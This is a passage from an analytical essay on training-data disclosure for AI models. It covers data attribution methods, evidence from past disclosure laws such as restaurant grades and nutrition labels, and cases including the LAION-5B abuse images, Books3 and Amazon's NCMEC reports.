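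The forecasting method is still far from ready to serve as a basis for regulation. On a test set where half the cases showed an increase, it was right 70 percent of the time. The datasets had only 1,000 examples each, and the behaviour consisted of answers to multiple-choice questions. When the team used the method's ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real collection of conversations, the resulting model gave better multiple-choice answers but showed no clear benefit in a test with longer conversations. The method also needs the results of many earlier training runs, which outsiders rarely have. Chen and colleagues suggest that forecasting could help outside auditors, and would suit a system in which developers publish their data but keep their weights private.

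### Tracing an answer back to its sources

An investigator often starts with something a model has already said. Search tools such as OLMoTrace can find the same words in the training data, but a match does not prove that the document influenced the answer. Training data attribution methods are meant to measure that influence. The most direct way would be to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the answers. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours to train on an advanced chip, so nobody can retrain a model for each of millions of documents.

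Researchers use an approximation instead. Each time a model trains on a document, it adjusts its weights to make that document more likely. The question is whether the adjustment also made the answer more likely. For a document z and an answer a, one common estimate is

influence(z, a) ≈ Σ η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(a)

where the sum runs over the steps at which the model trained on z, η is the size of the step, L is the model's error in predicting the text, and ∇L is the direction in which a change of weights would increase that error most. If the two directions largely agree, training on z also reduced the error on a, and the score is positive. If they conflict, it is negative. The method does not depend on shared wording, so it can connect an answer to a paraphrase that a search would miss.

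Rathi and Radford cite Roger Grosse and colleagues, who found that influence scores can vary greatly from word to word within one document, so a ranking of whole documents may hide the passage that mattered. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the average document contributed most in the middle of pre-training in all but the smallest model tested, and that the most influential kinds of text changed during training. An investigator would therefore want the order of the data and copies of the model from several points in training, which the OLMo releases include and most other releases do not.

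In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. Much of the text it learns from consists of its own attempts, which may exist only while training runs. If a developer published every task but kept no attempts, an investigator would have little to trace. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) discusses the limits of attribution in this setting.

### What disclosures about behaviour should contain

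Nearly all the firm findings about cause and effect come from comparing models that differ in their data, rather than from reading the data alone. An outsider would therefore learn more from a reasoned explanation that reports such a comparison, as the invented record for a sexual-content filter did, than from a terabyte of text. The explanation should also give the size of the models, because the effect may change with scale. Rathi and Radford's filter, for instance, worked better on larger models.

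Outsiders with the raw data could run their own comparisons, but only if they had the money to train a model. A summary that names subjects and languages can support rough guesses about a model's knowledge, but it gives almost no information about how the model tends to behave. A datasheet could help most by recording how the model's makers produced and selected any synthetic data.

Confidential access would help most with attribution, which requires both the data and the weights. With only the weights, which may be all the European Commission can demand, inspectors could test a model but not measure how its data shaped it.

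Post-training data deserves its own disclosure because a small amount can change how a model behaves. The datasets in Chen and colleagues' study had only 1,000 examples. Post-training data also comes last, so it can hide or reverse the behaviour an overseer would expect from the earlier data, as it did for two of Tice's models. Pre-training data is a better guide to what a model knows, and O'Brien's team found that knowledge left out at that stage was hard to restore later.

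A developer could separately list its post-training datasets in order of use, name the models that wrote or graded them, and state what the training rewarded. Test results from before and after each stage would help an outsider who notices a new behaviour see which few thousand examples to examine first. These datasets are small, so publishing them is technically easy, but some contain real people's conversations and would need confidential handling. Many would also be too small to require naming under the EU template's 3 percent rule for public datasets.

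## Whether published information changes what developers do

A developer could list all its post-training datasets in order, name the models that wrote them, and go on training as before. Legislatures that require disclosure usually hope it will also change what companies do. In *Targeted Transparency as Regulation* (2021), Kwoka and Dupey write that this might happen because publicity shames a company or because customers and investors take their money elsewhere. They report that studies of whether this works are mixed, if not negative. The rules on training data are too new to have much of a track record, so the best evidence comes from older disclosure rules for restaurants, factories, banks and food.

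### A chain from reader to company

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, analysed eighteen disclosure policies from the US and elsewhere and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. They use what they call the action cycle to explain why some policies still succeed. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) describe its steps in *The Political Economy of Transparency*. A law makes companies publish new information, and readers notice it, weigh it and change what they do. The companies then notice that change, weigh it and respond.

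A policy can change what people do without achieving its purpose. Congress wanted nutrition labels to reduce heart disease. If shoppers ignore the label on a packet of cookies, it has no effect. If they use it to choose cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, it affects what they buy but does not serve that purpose. Labelling works only if enough people buy cookies with less saturated fat and manufacturers change their products in response.

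Fung and colleagues argue that published information changes what companies do when it becomes part of people's routines. Readers have to want the information, understand it, and get it when and where they make a decision. The company also has to be able to see how readers react and respond. A carmaker with a design cycle of three or four years cannot respond quickly when buyers avoid cars prone to rolling over. A model developer has a similar problem, because it can't simply remove a dataset from a finished model and may have to wait for the next training run.

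Companies sometimes respond to a disclosure rule before the required information is published. US manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out, and food companies launched healthier products before nutrition labels became compulsory. A disclosure rule might therefore have much of its effect before anyone reads a disclosure.

The 2004 paper graded eight American policies on the research available at the time.

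| What companies or institutions disclose | Grade | Who acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Company finances | Highly effective | Investors, analysts and brokers |
| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles | Highly effective | Diners |
| Mortgage lending by race, gender, income and area | Highly effective | Advocacy groups and bank regulators |
| Nutrition labels | Moderately effective | Mostly well-educated, health-conscious shoppers |
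| Toxic releases from factories | Moderately effective | Legislators, regulators and, briefly, investors |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Moderately effective | Some employers, but few workers |
| Hospital safety records | Ineffective | Few patients |
| Plant closures, 60 days ahead | Ineffective | Few workers, who had little time to find other jobs |

### The case that disclosure usually fails

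The law professor Ben-Shahar writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". He and Carl Schneider had already argued this at length in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), for which they found several hundred disclosure rules in the statutes of three US states and surveyed the research on whether such rules help people decide.

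Much of that research suggests that people don't read the information companies give them. One software firm hid an offer of $1,000 in its licence terms, and it took four months and 3,000 downloads for anyone to claim it. In another study, about one online shopper in a thousand opened the terms of sale. Those pages averaged over 2,000 words, and the median visit lasted 29 seconds. Patients do read or listen, but even right after a careful explanation, they can commonly answer only a third to a half of simple questions about it.

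Ben-Shahar and Schneider think failure is built into mandated disclosure. Legislators must pick a real problem and the right facts, companies must collect and report those facts properly, and readers must find, understand and use them. The process can fail often even if each step usually works. If it had five independent steps that each succeeded 80% of the time, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

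Disclosure can also do damage. When New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on heart surgery, one study found that doctors and hospitals became reluctant to treat the most severely ill patients, who would have hurt their scores. A developer might likewise drop whatever is hardest to document, such as small minority-language websites with no clear licence, and keep its main sources unchanged.

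The two camps disagree mainly about what to do with the evidence. Both say that the conditions for success are demanding, but Fung and colleagues believe that careful design can meet them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider believe that careful design meets them so rarely that legislators should stop treating disclosure as the default. However, they criticise only standard information that a law makes a company give to someone facing a decision, such as a borrower or a patient. Their objection is serious for a training data notice for chatbot users, but much weaker for a dataset that researchers can search.

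### What happened in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grading was for years the favourite example of successful disclosure. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began grading restaurants A, B or C, with the grade displayed in the window. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, that diners had begun to favour cleaner restaurants, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the illness figure in 61 percent of the debates they could trace.

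The study's basic idea was to compare Los Angeles with the rest of California, and then to subtract the same comparison for digestive disorders that have nothing to do with food hygiene, such as ulcers:

effect = (ΔF in Los Angeles − ΔF elsewhere) − (ΔD in Los Angeles − ΔD elsewhere)

F is the logarithm of admissions for foodborne illness, D is the logarithm of admissions for the other disorders, and Δ is the change after grading began. The second bracket removes the effect of anything that changed hospital admissions generally. The method is sound only if Los Angeles and the comparison area would have had parallel trends without the grades.

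Ho and colleagues extended the five years of hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009, and found that admissions in Los Angeles and the rest of California had not followed parallel paths. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading started. Admissions in Los Angeles had already been falling since a peak in 1994, and they fell sharply around 1998 in neighbouring counties too. When the team applied the 2003 method to those counties, it found nearly the same benefit, even though they had never introduced grades. The original model had also assumed that foodborne and other digestive admissions outside Los Angeles followed a single trend. When the team dropped that assumption and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

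Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply. They still found a pronounced fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but acknowledged that it was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. The second comparison is fairer because those counties shared the outbreak. Grades may still have prevented some illness. In a working-paper version, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader explain that a few outbreaks account for most admissions, so a properly designed study could miss even a substantial benefit.

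Nobody in this exchange overturned the other two findings, on scores and on diners. But scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become more lenient. Harvard's Transparency Policy Project cites some evidence of growing leniency in Los Angeles, and earlier work by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Grades for training data summaries carry a similar risk, since a developer could go from a C to an A by filling in more fields without changing its training data.

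*Digitizing Disclosure* describes a later experiment, run with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, that posted hygiene scores where people choose restaurants. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to the others. A pop-up alert about the restaurants with the worst hygiene reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to receive another. The city already had the scores, so the effect came from where and how Yelp showed them.

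### Pounds of chemicals and grams of fat

After a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, Congress required US factories to report how many pounds of each toxic chemical they released, and the reports became the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell substantially over the next decade, but Fung and colleagues call the policy only moderately effective because the declines are hard to interpret. Some companies prevented pollution, while others switched to chemicals they did not have to report, which may have been more harmful, or changed how they estimated their releases.

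The public reaction was also weaker than the theory predicts. Share prices dropped when the first figures came out, but the figures had no apparent effect on house prices near the factories, and most communities did not organise against polluters. The figures mattered more to legislators and regulators, who had wanted stricter rules for over a decade and now had data to support them. Companies with national reputations responded to the threat of stricter rules and to the bad press. But the press often treated the number of pounds released as a measure of danger and named the "worst polluters" on that basis, which encouraged companies to reduce the weight of their releases rather than the risk they posed.

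Developers could also improve the figures they report about training data without changing the data. If a law made them report how many documents contained personal information, a developer could lower the number by using a detector that finds less of it. The count is more reliable if the developer also has to publish how it counted, or if an inspector can run a different detector on the same files.

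Much AI documentation is modeled on nutrition labels, which even Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede seem relatively successful. Sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell after labels disclosed their fat content. But tastes may have been changing already, and people who ate less of one fatty food tended to eat more of another. Fung and colleagues add that most food companies kept their usual recipes and introduced low-fat or low-salt versions alongside them. An AI developer could similarly offer one model trained on licensed data and leave its flagship product unchanged.

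Many labels were also wrong. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling's finding that 48 percent of products in random samples from 1994 had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two responsible agencies nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors can also sue, as the juice company POM Wonderful did over Coca-Cola's pomegranate drink. Regulators were investigating POM's own health claims at the time. AI developers could in principle police one another in the same way, but a company that scrapes the same sites as its rival has good reason not to sue first.

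Sesame labelling went wrong in another way, through over-reporting. When US food companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because listing it was less risky than leaving it out. People with the allergy then had fewer foods they could tell were safe. Similarly, Google's statement under the California law that its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material protects the company whatever the data contains. If every developer writes the same thing, readers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one.

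### Three gaps in rules on training data

Shen and colleagues draw on this history to describe three gaps through which a data disclosure rule can fail.

The facts a law requires developers to disclose may not serve its purpose. California's AB 2013 had too many purposes for a short disclosure form to serve. One legislative committee wanted consumers to make informed purchases, and another hoped to reduce bias, false answers, and privacy and copyright problems. The California Labor Federation supported the bill because it wanted workers to know what data lay behind any AI used to hire or assess them. A job applicant rejected by software learns nothing useful from the phrase "trillions of tokens". Shen and colleagues recommend choosing one clear aim and requiring the facts it needs, and they warn that disclosure is the wrong tool for some aims.

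A company may respond to a disclosure law by publishing nothing or by publishing something false. Publishing nothing can be rational if an honest answer invites a lawsuit. Suppose honesty would add a 5 percent chance of a 100-million-dollar copyright judgment, an expected cost of 5 million dollars. At 2,500 dollars each, even a thousand violations of California's law would cost only 2.5 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be 300 million euros for a company with sales of 10 billion, which could make disclosure the less expensive choice if the company expects the AI Office to impose it. Punishing false answers is harder because someone first has to establish what is true. Enforcement can also divert regulators from other work. Ho's 2012 study of New York concluded that restaurant grading had distorted how the city used its inspectors, and an AI regulator that spends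 its time pursuing incomplete forms has less time to check whether crawlers obey opt-outs.

Even an accurate and relevant disclosure may not change what a developer does. Readers may not understand it, as with the 50 or so forms that come with a US federal home loan, or they may have no other provider to switch to. The developer may also respond in the wrong way, by listing thousands of sources in no useful order or by relabelling sensitive data instead of using less of it.

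The gaps need different remedies, and closing one can leave the others open. A large fine for an incomplete California summary would produce twelve complete answers, but they still would not help the job applicant. Full publication, as with Olmo 3, largely closes the specification gap for someone looking for test questions in the data, but it puts no pressure on a developer that publishes nothing.

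### Customers with nowhere else to go

A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant's window can eat elsewhere. Someone who objects to how a chatbot's developer gathered its pre-training data usually cannot switch to one that gathered it differently, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. Shen and colleagues suggest that every model that is good at news writing may have needed copyrighted text. If so, honest disclosures about all of these models would be similar and give customers no reason to switch. Workers who were warned about chemicals had the same problem, since few could easily change jobs or make their employer use a different chemical.

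Customers do have a choice in some cases. They can choose Apertus, or an image model from Bria AI, which trains only on licensed pictures, if it does the job well enough. They also have a choice about their own conversations, because some developers that train on them let users opt out. A notice beside the chat box, with an opt-out switch, would reach users when they are making that choice. Such a notice is the closest thing in this field to a restaurant hygiene grade, but it covers only a small part of the training data.

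The survey by Smith and colleagues, conducted from October 2025 to April 2026, suggests that current practice serves ordinary users worst. Only 28 percent of the 250 users said it reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 percent of AI product builders and 49 percent of policymakers. The researchers also measured how far each feature's importance exceeded its perceived availability, with both on a scale from 0 to 100. The average gap across thirteen features was about 35 points for users and under 20 for builders.

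Training data had one of the widest gaps, but people can sincerely call something important and still not use it, so the gap does not show that users want better datasheets. When the researchers asked all 400 respondents which three features would help most with a simple factual question, 20 percent chose information about training data, 64 percent chose sources and 74 percent chose an explanation of the answer. For a question about a headache, only 22 percent of users chose information about training data. Only 32 percent of users had heard of model cards or used them, compared with 76 percent of builders.

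Business customers are more promising. When the 94 builders had to pick a model for a product, 31 percent put training data among their top three considerations. They had two fewer options, which may account for some of the difference. But builders also compare models before committing to one, employ people who can read the documents, and may be liable for what their products do. Chemical warnings followed the same pattern. They did little for workers, who understood about 60 percent of what the sheets said, but manufacturers and their industrial customers came to rely on them. In one survey, 30 percent of employers had switched to safer chemicals.

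### Readers who can make a developer answer

US mortgage disclosure rules show that disclosure can work even when the people it protects rarely read it. Since 1975, banks have had to report where they lend, and they now also report the race, gender and income of applicants. Few home buyers look at these figures, but advocacy groups have used them to build public cases against particular banks and to negotiate for more loans in poor areas. Regulators also consider the figures when a bank asks permission to merge, and researchers have found that banks tend to improve their lending before they apply. Disclosure alone doesn't explain these changes, because banks would have had much less to lose without the merger reviews.

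Journalists, researchers and litigants could act as intermediaries between developers and the public on training data. Journalists can report technical findings in ways that threaten a company's reputation. Researchers can compare developers, test their claims, and notice when a metric no longer measures anything useful. Litigants can take a disclosure to a judge, who can order the developer to produce more. Shen and colleagues want rules that equip these intermediaries, because a full account of how a developer gathered and processed its data would overwhelm the average consumer.

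These readers need more detail than the public does. In *Fudging the nudge*, his 2012 study of restaurant grading, Ho argues that detailed inspection records let outsiders examine how well a food safety programme works and explain the results to consumers more persuasively. A letter grade alone does not let anyone check the grader's work. Similarly, a journalist can do little with the statement that a developer used "publicly available" data, but a newsroom could spend months investigating a list of a million domains and give its readers only the findings.

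Intermediaries have their own interests and can make mistakes. Fung and colleagues note that an environmental group may exaggerate a danger to attract members, and reporters misread the toxic release figures. There may also be no intermediary. Every documented case in which chemical warnings and training helped workers came from a workplace with a union, and more than 90 percent of private-sector workers in the US had no union. Publishers and famous authors have lawyers and trade associations to read disclosures for them, but most people who label data or whose posts ended up in a crawl do not.

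### Which forms of transparency meet the conditions

Company accounts have the longest record of success, and they meet several conditions that the weaker policies don't. Every listed company reports the same kinds of information at regular intervals. Independent auditors check the figures, and a regulator can punish companies for false ones. Professional analysts read the reports, and a bad one can cost a company money within hours. Congress has also fixed the rules after each major failure, as it did when Enron hid its debts. The table applies these conditions to training data.

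| Form | Who could act on it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dataset release | Researchers, journalists and litigants with search tools | Publication by the largest commercial developers |
| Datasheet | Business customers, and data workers who can contradict it | An independent check, and somewhere to take a complaint |
| Aggregate summary | Regulators, and groups that compare developers | Names of sites and suppliers, and in California a common form |
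| Reasoned explanation | Affected groups that want a decision changed | A duty to publish it and to answer objections |
| Confidential access | Regulators and courts | Public findings, and regular inspections |

Confidential access currently comes closest to changing what developers do, because a regulator or judge who finds something wrong can make the developer change it. Of the public forms, the EU summary has the best chance, with a common template, a new edition for each new model and a large potential fine, but so far the answers have given readers too little to act on. California's summary meets almost none of the conditions. A raw release meets most of them for expert readers, but it comes mainly from developers who are already willing to be open, so it puts little pressure on the rest. Datasheets could influence developers through business customers, particularly if contracts made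 the seller liable for false answers. Reasoned explanations are the least tested, because they depend on a reviewer and no law has yet appointed one.

The mortgage example suggests a fairly easy improvement, which is to tie disclosure to a decision that the developer cares about. A health ministry choosing a model for its hospitals could refuse to consider any developer whose public summary named no websites, and could ask the finalists to explain how they filtered medical text. Developers would then know who was reading their disclosures and that a vague answer could lose them the contract.

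## Scandal from excerpts, and the harm done by secrecy

A developer that publishes more about its data to win such a contract also gives critics more to search. Some of what they find will be vile, because the web contains vile material. A newspaper can cause a scandal by printing this material out of context, without saying how common it was, whether the developer used it or how it affected the model. Developers sometimes cite this danger as a reason to keep data secret, but that argument holds only if such scandals are usually unfair and secrecy does less harm than they do.

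### What a page of excerpts can prove

Suppose one document in a million is vile. A corpus of 10 billion documents then holds 10,000 of them, and a reporter with a search tool needs perhaps twenty for a shocking article. If a second developer filters a corpus of the same size well enough to leave only a hundredth as many, 100 remain, and the reporter could write the same article about either company. A developer would have to get the rate below one in 500 million to leave fewer than twenty.

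Statisticians would express this as a likelihood ratio:

P(twenty excerpts | careless developer) / P(twenty excerpts | careful developer) ≈ 1

A ratio of one means the evidence should not change anyone's mind about which kind of developer this is. The excerpts do prove that the items are in the dataset.

To judge the developer, a reader has to know how common the items are in the dataset compared with the open web. If 50 pages in a million of the raw crawl are of this kind, their share has fallen by 98 percent in a dataset with one in a million, and doubled in a dataset with 100 in a million. The reader also has to know whether the items were used in training. The Olmo team's filters dropped about 85 percent of documents, so an excerpt from a raw crawl may be text that the developer discarded. Finally, the reader has to know how the items affected the model, which usually takes an experiment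 to establish.

Even the frequency is easy to get wrong, because false alarms can outnumber rare items, as in the earlier example of a publisher testing its archive. A detector that finds all 10,000 vile documents in this corpus but wrongly flags one in every 100,000 harmless ones will raise about 100,000 false alarms. A headline based on the total number of flagged documents would overstate the number of vile ones about elevenfold.

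Some material, though, should not stay in training data however rare it is. Possessing a photograph of a child being abused is a crime, and every new copy harms the child again. A low rate can at most help show that the developer was not unusually careless.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B in 2022 as an open dataset for training image models. It contains 5.85 billion web links with captions, taken from Common Crawl, but not the images themselves. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, used it to train their model.

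In December 2023 David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. Most American institutions cannot legally view such images, even to check them, according to a 404 Media report preserved in the AI Incident Database. Thiel's team therefore compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material. The researchers viewed no abuse content, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported the images' addresses to child protection organisations in the US and Canada, and the Canadian organisation confirmed matches where it could.

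In its takedown notice, LAION (2023) said it had applied its own rigorous filters before release and was temporarily withdrawing its datasets. Eight months later, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had checked the dataset against more than 16 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child protection groups, and against others from Thiel.

| What was counted | Number | Share of the dataset |
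|---|---|---|
| Live links to confirmed or likely abuse images (Stanford, December 2023) | 1,008 | One in 5.8 million |
| Links that matched any of the fingerprint lists (LAION, 2024) | 2,236 | One in 2.6 million |
| Entries removed from the standard cleaned version | 65 million | 1.1 percent |
| Entries removed from the stricter version | 176 million | 3.0 percent |

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of those links were probably dead by then. The true number could still be higher, because the bound covers only images that the organisations already knew about. The fingerprints LAION used also match only identical files, so they would miss a resized copy.

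The cleaned version removes about 29,000 entries for every link to a suspected illegal image. Most were removed because a classifier rated the picture as probably sexual and the caption contained suspicious words. Removing so many also keeps people from using the new version to find the illegal images. Anyone who still holds the old dataset can compare the two and delete the entries missing from the new one, but the illegal images are hidden among millions of others.

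The discovery of child sexual abuse images in LAION's dataset fully supports readers' demand that LAION clean it. It is little evidence for their conclusion that LAION was more careless than other developers, since no comparable count existed for anyone else. 404 Media, a technology news site, found some other evidence of carelessness in public chats where LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that their datasets contained such images. Thiel argued that nobody should have openly released a scrape of the whole web without much more rigorous checks, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

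The images' effect on Stable Diffusion is the least certain part. Thiel conceded in his report that they had not necessarily changed the model's output much, because a model that has learned about children and about sex can combine the two. He still advised reputable sites to stop offering downloads of older versions, particularly those without safeguards (Fortune, 2023). In 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face.

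On balance, oversight worked here. An outsider found illegal material that LAION's filters had missed, and LAION fixed the dataset and published how it did so. Human Rights Watch then used the same open access to report 399 links it believed exposed children's private information. LAION could confirm only some of them but removed them all.

The findings were handled worse than they needed to be. LAION says it learned of them from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. People could keep downloading the links during that time. Many already had copies by then, and the Observatory acknowledges that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central host holds the images.

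### A search box for pirated books

Books3 was a collection of pirated ebooks that an independent developer, Shawn Presser, put online in 2020. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, included it in The Pile. In February 2023, Meta named Books3 as a source in its paper on the first Llama model.

In August 2023, Reisner complained in *Revealed* that generative AI was "being made in secret". He had obtained the dataset, but the books came as long strings of text without a catalogue, so he had to extract titles and authors to work out what it contained. A month later his magazine, The Atlantic, put a search tool online where any author could look up her name (*These 183,000 Books Are Fueling the Biggest Fight in Publishing and Tech*).

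Some people in publishing thought this was sensationalist. Cader (2023), in *Yes, AI Was Trained on Your Book*, accused the magazine of collecting "rage clicks", since it had already told readers that the dataset was full of copyrighted books. But an author who knows that Books3 holds a great many books still doesn't know whether it holds hers. The objection to excerpts hardly applies here, because she is asking about one book, and its frequency in the corpus is irrelevant. Meta had reported in its own paper that it trained on Books3. The tool came close to the membership query that the photographer in an earlier example needed, and a journalist had to build it.

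An angry author might overlook the tool's limits. A match did not show that ChatGPT had learned from her novel, because OpenAI had not said that it used Books3. Authors who found no match may still have had their work used, for reasons Reisner explains in Literary Hub's *Alex Reisner on Covering Books3 and Fighting Piracy*.

The lawsuits began in July 2023, before the search tool existed, when Sarah Silverman and two other writers sued Meta. They relied on the paper in which Meta had named its sources. More suits followed, and according to Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024), authors cited Books3 in suits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Bloomberg. One group of authors also sued EleutherAI, which had published its dataset for free. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled for Meta, mainly because the writers had not produced good evidence that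 Llama harmed the market for their books. He added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

The outrage was mostly well aimed, because it led to a real dispute that courts could hear, but it also had unwelcome side effects. The main site that hosted Books3 took it down in August 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Independent researchers lost access, though companies that had already copied the dataset could keep their copies. Creative Commons reports that researchers and small companies still struggle to get digital books in bulk. Less than two weeks after Silverman sued, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuit was too recent to have caused this, but Meta's lawyers may well have expected it.

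### The climate scientists' emails

The best example of misleading excerpts comes from outside AI. In November 2009, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and published more than 1,000 emails from its Climatic Research Unit, which maintains one of the main records of global temperature. The intruder later released thousands more and described an archive of about 220,000. Somebody hostile had selected the first batch, which was under half a percent of the total.

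In the most quoted email, from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote that he had used a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, but many readers took the phrase as an admission that actual temperatures were falling. Researchers use the density and width of rings to estimate temperatures from before thermometers existed. After about 1960, the estimates from some northern trees stopped matching thermometer readings. For a graph on the cover of a report, Jones had replaced the recent tree-ring values with measured temperatures.

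Several inquiries followed. A committee of the British parliament found no reason to doubt the scientific consensus. The largest inquiry, which the university commissioned from the former civil servant Muir Russell, reported in July 2010 that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt. To test the accusation that the unit had manipulated the temperature record, his team downloaded public data from weather stations, wrote their own program in less than two days, and got much the same curve. This was a far better check than reading any number of emails, and it was possible only because the underlying data was largely public.

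But the inquiries also found fault with the scientists. Russell called the 1999 graph misleading because its caption did not explain the substitution. He also found a consistent failure to be properly open. Jones had asked colleagues to delete emails about an international climate report, and Britain's information regulator said the university had not dealt with requests for information as the law required. By then it was too late to prosecute. In 2011 the unit published nearly all the station data it had withheld. The outrage over the secrecy was therefore justified, although most of the outrage was about the science and was misplaced.

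The leak damaged public opinion, but its effect is hard to isolate. Surveys by Yale and George Mason universities found that the share of Americans who believed global warming was happening fell from 71 percent in late 2008 to 57 percent in January 2010, but there was also a recession and a cold winter in that period. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, who ran the surveys, concluded in 2013 that the emails had significantly reduced belief in global warming and trust in scientists, but that the loss of trust was mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. Belief had partly recovered, to 61 percent, by June 2010, a month before Russell reported. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith (2014) found that web searches for sceptical phrases rose sharply after the leak, but found no effect that lasted more than a few months.

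AI developers would face a similar risk if someone leaked their internal messages about data. A message like "Drop the medical stuff, it's killing our scores" might refer to a million spam pages selling pills. An outsider could find out by looking at the data the filter removed, if the developer had kept it.

### How people talk when they know they will be quoted

Exposure can also change what people are willing to say on the record. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied this at the US Federal Reserve in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had long taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes. Its members believed the staff erased the tapes afterward. In 1993 they learned that transcripts had survived, and under pressure from Congress the Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.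 Economists could therefore compare how the same members spoke before and after they knew the public would read their words.

Other things also changed around 1993, so the researchers compared members with different amounts of experience. Newcomers have more to prove, and publicity should affect them more. The estimate is

effect = (change among newer members) − (change among veterans)

and an algorithm that sorts speech into topics supplied many of the measurements. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, the newer members covered more topics and used more figures, which suggests that they prepared better. When it debated what to do, they interrupted less, raised fewer topics and spoke more like the chairman, Alan Greenspan. Publicity made them more diligent and more conformist.

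To find out which effect mattered more, the researchers measured how much other members later took up the topics that a person had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, so the researchers cautiously conclude that the gain in preparation outweighed the loss of debate. However, greater influence does not show that the committee set better interest rates, and the finding may not apply to a data team, which differs from a committee of public officials whose meetings follow a fixed agenda.

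For training data, the finding supports publishing a prepared record of each decision and showing the discussion behind it only to inspectors. An engineer who thinks a filter is harming gay teenagers should be able to say so bluntly in a meeting. If she expects to read her words in a newspaper, she may stay quiet, and the published record will not include her disagreement. Delaying publication only partly solves this, since a five-year delay did not stop the newer Fed members from changing how they spoke.

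### The same material behind closed doors

Amazon's experience suggests that secret datasets are not necessarily cleaner than open ones, which weakens fear of scandal as a reason for secrecy. In January 2026 Bloomberg revealed that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected child abuse images in material gathered to train its AI models. Amazon had reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such material. The full story appears in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon had scanned the data against a database of known images and says that it removed the matches before training.

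The reports were useless to the police because they contained almost nothing about where the images came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online. Amazon replied that it doesn't have that information because of how it obtains the data. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company says it warned NCMEC of this in 2024. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 1.1 million Amazon reports from 2025 with no actionable information.

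| | LAION-5B | Amazon's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the images | Outside researchers | Amazon's own scan |
| Number | 1,008 live links, later 2,236 matches | 1.1 million reports in 2025, many of them probably false matches |
| Did developers train on them? | Yes, at least in part | No, according to Amazon |
| Could outsiders trace the source? | Yes, from the links | No |
| What followed | Withdrawal for eight months, a cleaned version, and the removal of a popular model | Bad press |

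The two counts are not comparable, because Amazon deliberately set its scan to flag too much and nobody outside the company knows how many files it scanned. Amazon did behave better in one respect than the companies that trained on LAION-5B unchecked, because it checked its data first. But Stanford's findings let child protection groups pursue the websites that hosted the pictures. Amazon either withheld where its data came from or didn't know, so those groups had nowhere to start.

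Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that scans of their training data had also turned up possible abuse images, which they reported. Meta would not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said that it had not reported any from its training data. An NCMEC official described the other companies' reports as few but detailed, although NCMEC's own figures for the year include more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in training data from companies other than Amazon. Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection tools, told Bloomberg that anyone who gathers enough of the internet will collect these images.

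Amazon's secrecy also led to a scandal over a total reported without context. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported 485,000 AI-related reports of abuse material in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* shows that the headline was badly wrong. NCMEC's form had a single box labelled "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it for real photographs it had found in training data. None of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image, so at least 78 percent of the total did not.

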